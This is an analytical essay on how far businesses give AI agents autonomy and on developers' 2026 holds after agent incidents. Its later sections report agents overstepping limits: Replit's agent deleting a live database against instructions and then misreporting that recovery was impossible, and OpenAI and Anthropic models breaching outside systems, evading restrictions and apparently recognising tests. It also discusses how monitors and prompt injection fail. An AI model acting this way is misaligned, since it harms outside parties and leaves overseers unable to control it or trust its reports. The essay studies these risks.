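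The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developer.

Review was clearly under strain, but the company still doubled its output by having people review less of it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this temptation, and the added risk did not stop the company from giving in to it. The company also saw no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss defects, outages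 and code that is hard to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it was enthusiastic about AI, had many new code repositories and did not limit spending on the tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether writing more code led to more released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with AI autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no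 increase in total usage.

The study attributes the gap to human bottlenecks and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity this low means that extra AI work adds little unless people also do more. The estimate doesn't show which human work is the bottleneck. It could be reviewing code, but it could also be deciding what to build, testing the product or finding customers. More reviewers wouldn't help if users had no time for another app. The study is therefore good evidence that writing code was not the only constraint, but weaker evidence that checking code was the main one.

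### Approval without checking

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes either uses up much of the time the agent saves or becomes a formality. Code review provides some evidence on this dilemma.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong. About half of all pull requests were already approved without any comment before the mandate, so AI increased an existing habit.

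Open-source projects show similar behaviour. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more mixed picture, based on 224 organisations with public AI code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people caused much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", who showed stronger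 signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable, so these contributors were already less likely to have their work reviewed.

This evidence all comes from code, where mistakes are often easy to undo, so it may not apply to a clerk approving payments or a doctor approving a diagnosis. It still casts doubt on any calculation that assumes attentive reviewers. In the clinical audit, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would fail if reviewers' accuracy dropped below about 81%.

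### Cheaper ways to check

Optimists reply that people don't need to do most of the checking. Ordinary software can run thousands of tests on new code, or block any refund larger than the original purchase. A second AI model can read the agent's work and pass anything suspicious to a person. Where actions are reversible, a company can let the agent proceed and correct mistakes afterwards. For example, a shop that holds refund payments for a day can cancel mistaken ones without having staff approve every refund.

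These methods work best when errors are easy to recognise. A fixed rule can block an oversized refund at almost no cost, but it can't detect that a customer's story is false or that an agent has overlooked a relevant blood test in a long medical record. Checking for these errors may mean repeating much of the agent's work. Being able to undo an action also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

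AI monitors are the most flexible option, but they can share the agent's faults. Suppose the refund agent fails once in 500 tasks and a monitor misses 10% of failures. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the failure, one failure gets through per 5,000 tasks. If half of the agent's failures come from a misunderstanding the monitor shares, the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so about one failure gets through per 900 tasks. The monitor would then cut failures by 45% instead of the 90% the shop expected.

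Several models made the same mistake about a brand name in the simulated computer shop, and a monitor that ran the same search would probably have approved their answer. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, could also mislead a monitor that reads the same material. A different model, a monitor with different information, or a simple rule would be less likely to fail when the agent does.

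Although the researchers didn't measure how many faults each kind of reviewer caught, the software company's experience shows that a company will rely on AI reviewers before anyone knows how well they work. Cheap checks are therefore likely to shorten the release lag even where they work poorly, because they make it easier for a company to believe it has dealt with the risk.

### The price of running an agent

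Developers usually charge for a model by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Agents use many tokens because the model rereads much of its earlier work at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports on coding tasks run with little reasoning. About 90% of the tokens were reused input, which providers sell at a discount, and they made up 27% of the bill. The model's output was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. An agent that writes or reasons at greater length can therefore cost much more even if the price per token stays the same.

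*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an error range of 10% to 59%. The list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the decline came from better models going on sale at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. In the first seven months of 2026, the price for a given level of ability did not fall.

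A company cares more about the price of a completed task, and estimates of that price vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

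Zhu also tried to measure the price per task. Two versions of the calculation showed a rise and one showed a fall, but the margins of error were too wide to establish either, so Zhu withdrew an earlier per-task result in the November 2026 version of the paper. The calculation relied on token counts from the summer of 2026, so it couldn't show whether models had used more or fewer tokens per task before then. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimate that the price per task falls by a factor of 13 each year. Zhu's data can't test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

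Ord has argued that running costs will remain a heavy burden because developers incur them on every use and can't spread them across uses like the cost of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Some of the disagreement arises because buyers want different things. A shop that needs an agent only to process refunds can switch to cheaper models as they appear. If a company always wants the newest agent so that it can hand over longer jobs, its costs may rise.

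The faster costs fall, the less time cost alone could hold an agent back. A task that costs ten times too much to automate becomes affordable within 12 to 17 months if costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year. It would take about four and a half years if costs fell only as fast as Zhu's price per token.

Agents are already cheap enough for many tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that agents complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. The software company in the study by He and colleagues was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, up from $42 nine months earlier. That is roughly $19 per pull request. A reviewer paid $60 an hour costs about the same for 20 minutes, so careful checking can easily cost more than the agent.

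### When computing power runs short

Providers may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants an agent. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand can grow faster still. The software company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold in nine months, and the industry could not have met demand if every customer's spending had grown that fast.

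In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on subscribers' use of Claude Code, after some customers had left it running around the clock. Subscribers on its most expensive plans could buy more use at the standard rates. The limits capped how much work customers could get for a fixed fee, but they didn't restrict what the agent was allowed to do, and Anthropic kept selling it. Anthropic has also been adding capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of computing capacity can make agents more expensive or slow their spread, but it gives a provider no particular reason to keep a person in charge of them.

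## How much autonomy businesses have given agents so far

A company that can afford agents still has to decide how much to let them do. Surveys often don't separate three questions: whether a company uses agents at all, whether it uses any in production, and what those agents may do without a person's approval. A bank whose staff are trying out a research agent and a shop whose refund agent pays customers directly could both report that they use AI agents. Even if the argument about unreliable agents is right, companies could still use agents widely, as long as they keep a person in charge of anything that could go badly wrong.

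### Why production rates run from 2% to 57%

Published estimates of the share of companies with agents in production differ by a factor of almost 30. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a paper on the records agents leave, lists five: 57.3% from LangChain, 24% from the research firm Forrester, 11% from Deloitte, 5% from MIT's Project NANDA and 2% from Capgemini. Solozobov attributes the spread to different thresholds for what counts as production. Capgemini's figure, for example, includes only agents running at scale.

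The samples differ too. LangChain makes software for building agents, so its 1,340 respondents probably include many professional agent developers. Breunig (2025), in *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption*, notes that NANDA's figure covers applications that companies built themselves, while a Google Cloud report counted ChatGPT and Copilot as agents. An office where everyone uses ChatGPT could therefore count as a success in Google's report and a failure in NANDA's. Breunig concludes that employees readily adopt off-the-shelf tools, while companies struggle to build reliable ones of their own.

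The answer depends on the threshold even within a single survey. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. They defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

| Threshold | Companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
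| At least experimenting with agents | 73% | 59% |
| At least piloting them | 57% | 40% |
| Scaling them in at least one business function | 40% | 22% |

The share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies barely changed. But a company counts as scaling agents if it does so in only one function, and large companies have more functions. Across all respondents, no more than about 12% were scaling agents in any given function. Respondents also judged for themselves whether they were "scaling", and their answers don't show whether anyone approves the agents' actions.

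Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap. Three quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had agents doing meaningful work in production beyond glorified chatbots.

### What agents in production may do

The most detailed evidence on how much autonomy businesses give agents comes from people who build them. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied which technical methods make deployments successful. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described an agent in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

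A ten-step limit greatly reduces the risk of compounding errors. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. The limit offers much less protection against a single harmful action, since an agent can delete a database in one step.

The teams restricted their agents in several ways. One team's agent for diagnosing faults could read production systems but not change them, and it wrote bug reports for engineers to review. At another company, engineers carried out the agent's recommendations themselves. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it used a sandbox, an isolated environment where changes were tested automatically before going further. Teams also described releasing agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did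 less harm and an expert was usually nearby.

Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes run for more steps than deployed agents, so builders seem to reduce autonomy when they put agents into production. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, with many agents that each have limited authority. But some of the limits have more mundane causes, as builders also told the researchers that they capped the number of steps to keep response times down.

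In the survey, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge in developing agents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Taken at face value, this weakens the claim that liability is the main restraint. If fear of lawsuits were holding agents back, more builders would presumably have chosen compliance or governance.

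However, engineers are the wrong people to settle the question, because they spend their days trying to make agents work. A company's lawyers might well produce a different ranking. Reliability and liability also enter the deployment condition together, in the company's expected loss (s·p·L). Engineers work on the probability of an error, but the company cares about that probability because it expects to bear some of the loss. Agents that dealt with outsiders had the tightest restrictions in the study, which suggests that both the frequency and the consequences of errors mattered.

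A larger problem is that all 86 agents had reached at least a pilot. The sample leaves out any agent that a legal department stopped at the proposal stage. It will therefore understate obstacles that stop projects early, and liability may well be one of them. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents partly through their own networks, an online course and events for agent builders, and they advise readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

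Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI, has commissioned polls that cover stalled agents. In *95% of Data Leaders Admit They Can't Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025), 52% of 812 senior data executives said they had delayed or blocked an agent because they couldn't explain its decisions. In a later Dataiku poll of 600 chief information officers (CIOs), reported by CIO Dive, 85% said that gaps in traceability or explanation had delayed or stopped AI projects. An unexplained decision is a technical fault, but it costs a company money mainly when a regulator, auditor or angry customer asks about it. These answers suggest that concerns about accountability stop more agents than the builders' ranking implies. However, the polls don't show how long the delays lasted, and Dataiku has an interest in the results because it sells a product meant to fix the problem.

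### Twelve companies by level of autonomy

In *Agentic AI in Industry* (May 2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson used interviews with 16 practitioners to sort software work at 12 companies by the most autonomous practice each company had in production.

| Level | What the company has in production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only tools that staff use on their own initiative | 0 |
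| 1 | AI assistants that the company provides | 7 |
| 2 | Agents that own a bounded task, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | Agents that delegate subtasks to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents that build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents that monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves | 0 |

Twelve companies are too few to give a reliable percentage. The researchers also recruited through professional networks that favoured people familiar with AI, so a random sample would probably have included more companies at the bottom of the scale.

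Four of the companies had experimental agents that could do more than their production agents did. One, in a safety-regulated industry, had built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, judged their severity and drew up a table of requirements. Its safety work required documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the company couldn't provide them for a system that might answer differently each time, so unreliability clearly delayed the release. Every Level 2 company kept at least one person checking the output, and the Level 3 company still needed people to judge whether its agents had done what was wanted.

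### How coding agents got more freedom

Anthropic can observe how much freedom people give its coding agent, Claude Code, rather than rely on self-reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

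The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, and contrasts the 45 minutes with the nearly five-hour time horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The inference may be right, but the contrast adds little support, because METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour job in about 43 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

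New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening. But people who had bad experiences with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the trend partly reflects who kept using it.

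The same study sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, often without seeing what happened after the action. Human involvement was less common in highly complex work (67%) than in the simplest tasks (87%). Approving every action is harder when a task involves hundreds of them, so people may oversee agents less as the work gets more complex.

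By August 2026, manual approval in Claude Code had become largely a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans to have a classifier check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

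To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they were probably less careful than an engineer would be with a live system. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this result, since customers using the classifier produced about 25% more pull requests.

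Even with those reservations, this is strong evidence against the premise that no cheap fix exists, at least for coding. The classifier still missed about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But a safeguard can replace a human reviewer without making the agent reliable, as long as it does better than someone who has approved so many requests that they no longer check them carefully.

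The change of default also shows that customers don't always decide how much authority to delegate. Many users will never change the setting, so in practice Anthropic decided for them. But it left the check optional at first for its largest customers and gave their administrators time to review it.

### Rollbacks

Sinch, a Swedish company that sells customer messaging infrastructure to businesses, commissioned a survey of 2,527 senior decision makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees (Sinch, 2026). In the survey, 74% said their companies had shut down or rolled back an AI agent for customer communications after a governance failure, yet 98% said they were increasing their investment in such systems.

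Sinch's press release gives the 74% rollback figure as a share of all enterprises, but *The AI Production Paradox* (Sinch, 2026) gives it as a share of those that had deployed an agent. According to Sinch, 62% of companies had an agent live and 75% of those had rolled one back, which is about 46% of the whole sample. For the figure to reach 74% of all companies, nearly three quarters of those without a live agent would have had to launch one and withdraw it. The narrower reading is much more plausible, and it means that roughly half of the companies surveyed had rolled back an agent.

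A rollback may also be minor, since restoring last week's version for an afternoon counts the same as closing the service for good. A company with several agents also has several chances to report one. If each agent had a one-in-four chance of a rollback, a company with five would have a 76% chance of at least one. This might help explain why the rate was higher, at 81%, among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch suggests that these companies notice failures that others miss, and both explanations may be true.

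Exposure of personal data was the leading cause of the rollbacks, at 31% of companies, followed by false or damaging statements at 22% and a lack of auditability at 16%. So the failures caused losses, and the companies bore enough of them to act. This supports the argument's first two premises, but it counts against the premise about foresight, because a company can only roll back an agent it has already released. Most of these companies would have fixed or withheld their agents if they had anticipated the failures and taken them seriously.

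A rollback is therefore evidence that a company released an agent before it was ready, then corrected the mistake. Whether it lengthens the release lag depends on what the company does next. The failure has reduced the agent's authority if the company relaunches it with a clerk approving its messages, but has changed very little if the company patches the fault and restores the same permissions a week later. Sinch's published figures don't distinguish between these outcomes, although the nearly universal increases in investment suggest that permanent withdrawal is rare.

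TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* reports that 31% of the 685 CIOs in a 2026 Dataiku poll across eight countries had seen an agent break a company policy in a way that affected the business or a customer. In Britain, the share was 53%. Another 48% caught a violation before it did harm, according to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, and only 10% could reliably find and contain a misbehaving agent within two hours. In research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, just 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions.

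Dataiku, like Sinch, profits if executives worry about their agents, and "policy violation" can mean anything from an overly friendly email to a data leak. But the answers would have to be greatly exaggerated to be consistent with companies holding agents back until they are under control. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* also reports that 67% of the CIOs had more than 50 agents in production and that 47% had switched off more than 20 during the year. Some of the agents they switched off presumably caused trouble, while others may just have been useless.

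### Who decides inside the company

Companies may release agents too early because the people who expect the blame are often not the people who deploy them. Workato, which sells software for controlling corporate AI, commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision makers in the United States. According to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026), three in four believed IT leaders would take the blame if an agent exposed data, broke policy or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought they would lose their job after a serious public incident. But six in ten said IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. Business units or individual employees deployed a third of agents without IT's oversight.

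Nearly two thirds of these executives expected a serious incident at their own company within 18 months. A sales manager who sets up an agent to answer enquiries saves time, but the head of IT has to investigate if something goes wrong. The deployment condition treats a company as a single decision-maker with one loss share, s, but the sales manager's personal share may be close to zero even if the company's is 100%. Making companies liable for their agents would not change that manager's incentives unless the company also controlled who could deploy agents.

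### Klarna, Replit and Bun

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The company kept the assistant, and later that year credited it with the work of 853 staff.

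Siemiatkowski complained of lower quality rather than a lawsuit or a disaster. One mediocre answer does little harm, but a company that gives millions of them can lose customers, and it can learn this only by using the agent to serve them. Klarna was probably not alone, since ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* mentions a Gartner analysis suggesting that other companies had backtracked and were rehiring staff. Unreliability limited what Klarna's agent did, but only after the company had used it at full scale for more than a year.

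In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had instructed the agent to change nothing. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

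Lemkin relied on an instruction to his agent when he needed a barrier. Separating test data from live data was standard practice long before AI agents, and Replit could have required it before the incident. Once Replit did, the agent could no longer do one kind of damage and remained nearly as useful. Replit kept selling the agent throughout. The case supports Kapoor and Narayanan's later judgement that known controls would prevent many incidents, but that companies don't reliably adopt them in advance.

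In 2026 coding agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. Porting means adapting existing software to a new setting without changing its behaviour. It suits agents unusually well because the old version shows what the new one should do, programmers can run the same tests on both, and the owner can keep using the original if the result is bad. Anthropic also sells coding agents and gains from a successful demonstration, so another company with the same software might have waited longer to use agents for this.

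### Why coding moved first

The Bun port suggests that coding agents succeeded early because programmers can test and reverse their work. A compiler rejects some faulty code at once, test suites catch more, and version control can restore earlier versions. Pan and colleagues found that most other agents lack such quick feedback. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval comes late or the company loses money. The 12 companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied used agents mostly for work close to code, and less for requirements and system design, which are harder to test.

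Usage figures fit this explanation. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Coding agents make many small edits, so counting individual actions exaggerates the lead, but software engineering would probably lead anyway. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

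Testability isn't the only possible explanation. Programmers build the agents and try them on their own work first. Their materials are already digital, and there is a vast amount of public code for training. The agent also runs in tools programmers use every day, so nobody has to connect it to older software, such as a 20-year-old claims system. These factors would have favoured coding even if its mistakes had been hard to find.

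In Sinch's survey, 62% of companies had customer-service agents live, even though an agent's reply to a customer is difficult to test in advance and can't easily be taken back, as Air Canada discovered with its chatbot. Replacing cheap labour was apparently reason enough to release them. However, many customer-service agents have been shut down at some point, while coding agents have mostly gained freedom with experience. Testing and reversibility therefore seem to explain how much authority an agent can keep better than they explain whether a company releases it.

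### Risk, or data and habit

Another possible explanation for slow adoption, largely unrelated to danger, is that companies need years to organise their data, connect old systems and change how people work, as factories did with electricity. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) describes a survey by Veeam, a data-management company, in which most executives said that outdated, contradictory or inaccessible data was already holding their AI back. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found barriers that included scattered documentation and agents' weak grasp of companies' private code and terminology. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three quarters of the companies gaining most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. One of the McKinsey researchers concludes that the limiting factor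 is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change.

The difference between large and small companies supports this view. Large companies are nearly twice as likely as smaller ones to be scaling agents, and only their rate rose much in the past year. Fear of liability should make them slower, because they have more money to lose in court and reputations to protect. Their lead seems more likely to come from having the staff and budgets for integration, although they can also afford better safeguards.

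The two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. An agent that can't see half of a customer's records will make more mistakes, so a data problem can look like unreliability. Unreliability can also be mistaken for habit. Business leaders told Project NANDA that their AI pilots failed mainly because employees were unwilling to adopt new tools. Breunig replies that the employees, who happily used ChatGPT, were being rational, because the pilot tools didn't work consistently.

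Businesses also hold agents back for financial reasons. Forrester puts uncertain returns first among the obstacles, since most companies can't justify putting agents into production for anything beyond narrow savings. It also says that logging every autonomous action and defending it to an auditor currently costs too much, and calls risk management the real constraint. A company that shelves an agent because of compliance costs might describe the decision as financial, and a survey would record it that way.

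Even where integration is not much of an obstacle, businesses and users have given agents different amounts of authority. The company that had gone furthest in the 12-company study, the only one at Level 3, ran on a single cloud platform with few old systems, but its staff still had to check what the agents produced. Claude Code needs little integration, and its users began by approving most actions, then gave up much of that control within months. Better data and newer systems would probably bring many more agents into production. How quickly those agents gain authority will likely depend on whether someone can build a check for their kind of work that takes as little effort to run as Anthropic's classifier. The safety-regulated company hadn't found one for its risk assessments.

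## Whether trouble controlling agents has delayed their developers

Trouble controlling agents has delayed some developers, but the delays have been short. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training, and OpenAI shelved a new model because it didn't stay reliably within its instructions. By contrast, Replit went on selling its coding agent in 2025 after the agent deleted a customer's database. Most of the known incidents involved agents that no customer was using.

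### Doing a task badly and going too far

Suppose the refund shop caps its agent's payments at $200 and owes a customer $350. An unreliable agent might send $35, while a more resourceful one might find a manager's password, raise the cap and send the full $350. A test that checked only the amount paid would count the second case as a success, even though the shop never authorised what the agent did.

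As agents become more capable, they send the wrong amount less often. They may also break limits more often, because getting round a limit takes skill. The chance that an agent breaks a limit during a task is

b × t × g

where b is the chance that a limit stands in its way, t is the chance that it then tries to get round the limit, and g is the chance that the attempt works. To take invented figures, suppose a limit blocks one task in 20 and the agent tries to get round it one time in ten. If 5% of its attempts work, it breaks a limit once in 4,000 tasks. A more capable agent with the same habits, whose attempts work 80% of the time, does so once in 250. To be as safe as the weaker agent, it would have to try 16 times less often.

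Agents may also become harder to control in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model built to work for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that, according to OpenAI, earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, while this one often kept trying. The model posted to public pages on GitHub after OpenAI told it to communicate only through Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses involved and resumed internal use on a limited scale.

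A developer can't simply train this persistence away, because customers want it. An agent that gives up at the first error message is little use for a day-long job. The same trade-off led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

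In the deployment condition, persistence raises the value of a completed task (V). It can also raise the probability of a failure (p) and the loss from one (L), since an agent that can break into a payment system can do more damage there than one that can only mistype an amount. But more capable agents don't have to overreach more often, because developers can train them to attempt it less. OpenAI says it did so with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September.

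### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face hack, and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. At the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a similar comparison, in which the older model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the newer one never did.

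The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a contrary result. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so the harm can spread well beyond one victim. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

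The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the institute counted completed attacks, which depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If both models had tried equally often, Astra would have needed to succeed 4.6 times as often as the other to produce the gap. That is plausible for a model that OpenAI considers far better at finding and exploiting security flaws. But Astra must still have tried in at least 29.2% of the institute's runs, so its perfect score on OpenAI's decoys doesn't carry over to other settings.

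Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's decoys as a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when it is being tested, and quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's successor shows more signs of this. If models behave better when they detect a test, developers will find it harder to know when an agent is ready. OpenAI might also have sold a better version of Astra than the one the institute tested, and customers' copies run with the classifiers on. The institute published its result 25 days after the release began, and OpenAI kept the model on sale.

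### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face hack in July was the most serious of the known incidents, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until a week after it happened. OpenAI's agents also got into four other services, which the company has not named, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number covers incidents of every size, and being notified doesn't mean that an organisation suffered a loss.

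During internal training and testing, OpenAI's models also gained access to Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted the company had responded badly.

Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three of the company's models committed breaches during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* adds that Claude's unintended actions reached some US government websites, and that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

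On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training consulted an outside chatbot it had no permission to use while trying, unsuccessfully, to identify a person mentioned in a blog. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an expected automatic stop didn't happen. The harm was trivial, but the delay would have mattered a great deal if the agent had been attacking a hospital. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt further output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

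All of these agents were in training, testing or internal use. OpenAI tested the safeguards on its commercial products after the Hugging Face hack and believes they would have prevented it. If it is right, its customers had better-controlled agents than its own researchers did. The people who suffered the breaches were neither customers nor employees, and had no say in whether the tests went ahead.

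### What the developers held back

The table lists the main holds. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards good results.

| What the developer held back | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July hack | By 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | After the July hack | 28 August | More than two weeks |
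| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | 3 September | "A certain number of weeks" |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Disclosed on 31 August | No date published | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | 50 days |

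Anthropic's pauses are the hardest to assess. In mid-August the company still insisted that its safety measures were good enough to make slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments.

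Concern about controlling GPT-6 Astra was only part of the reason for its delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the slowdown to 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. At that level a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI was worried both that criminals would use such a model and that the model would act without authorisation. Even if OpenAI could fully control Astra, it would still have needed to guard against criminal use, so some of the delay would probably have happened anyway.

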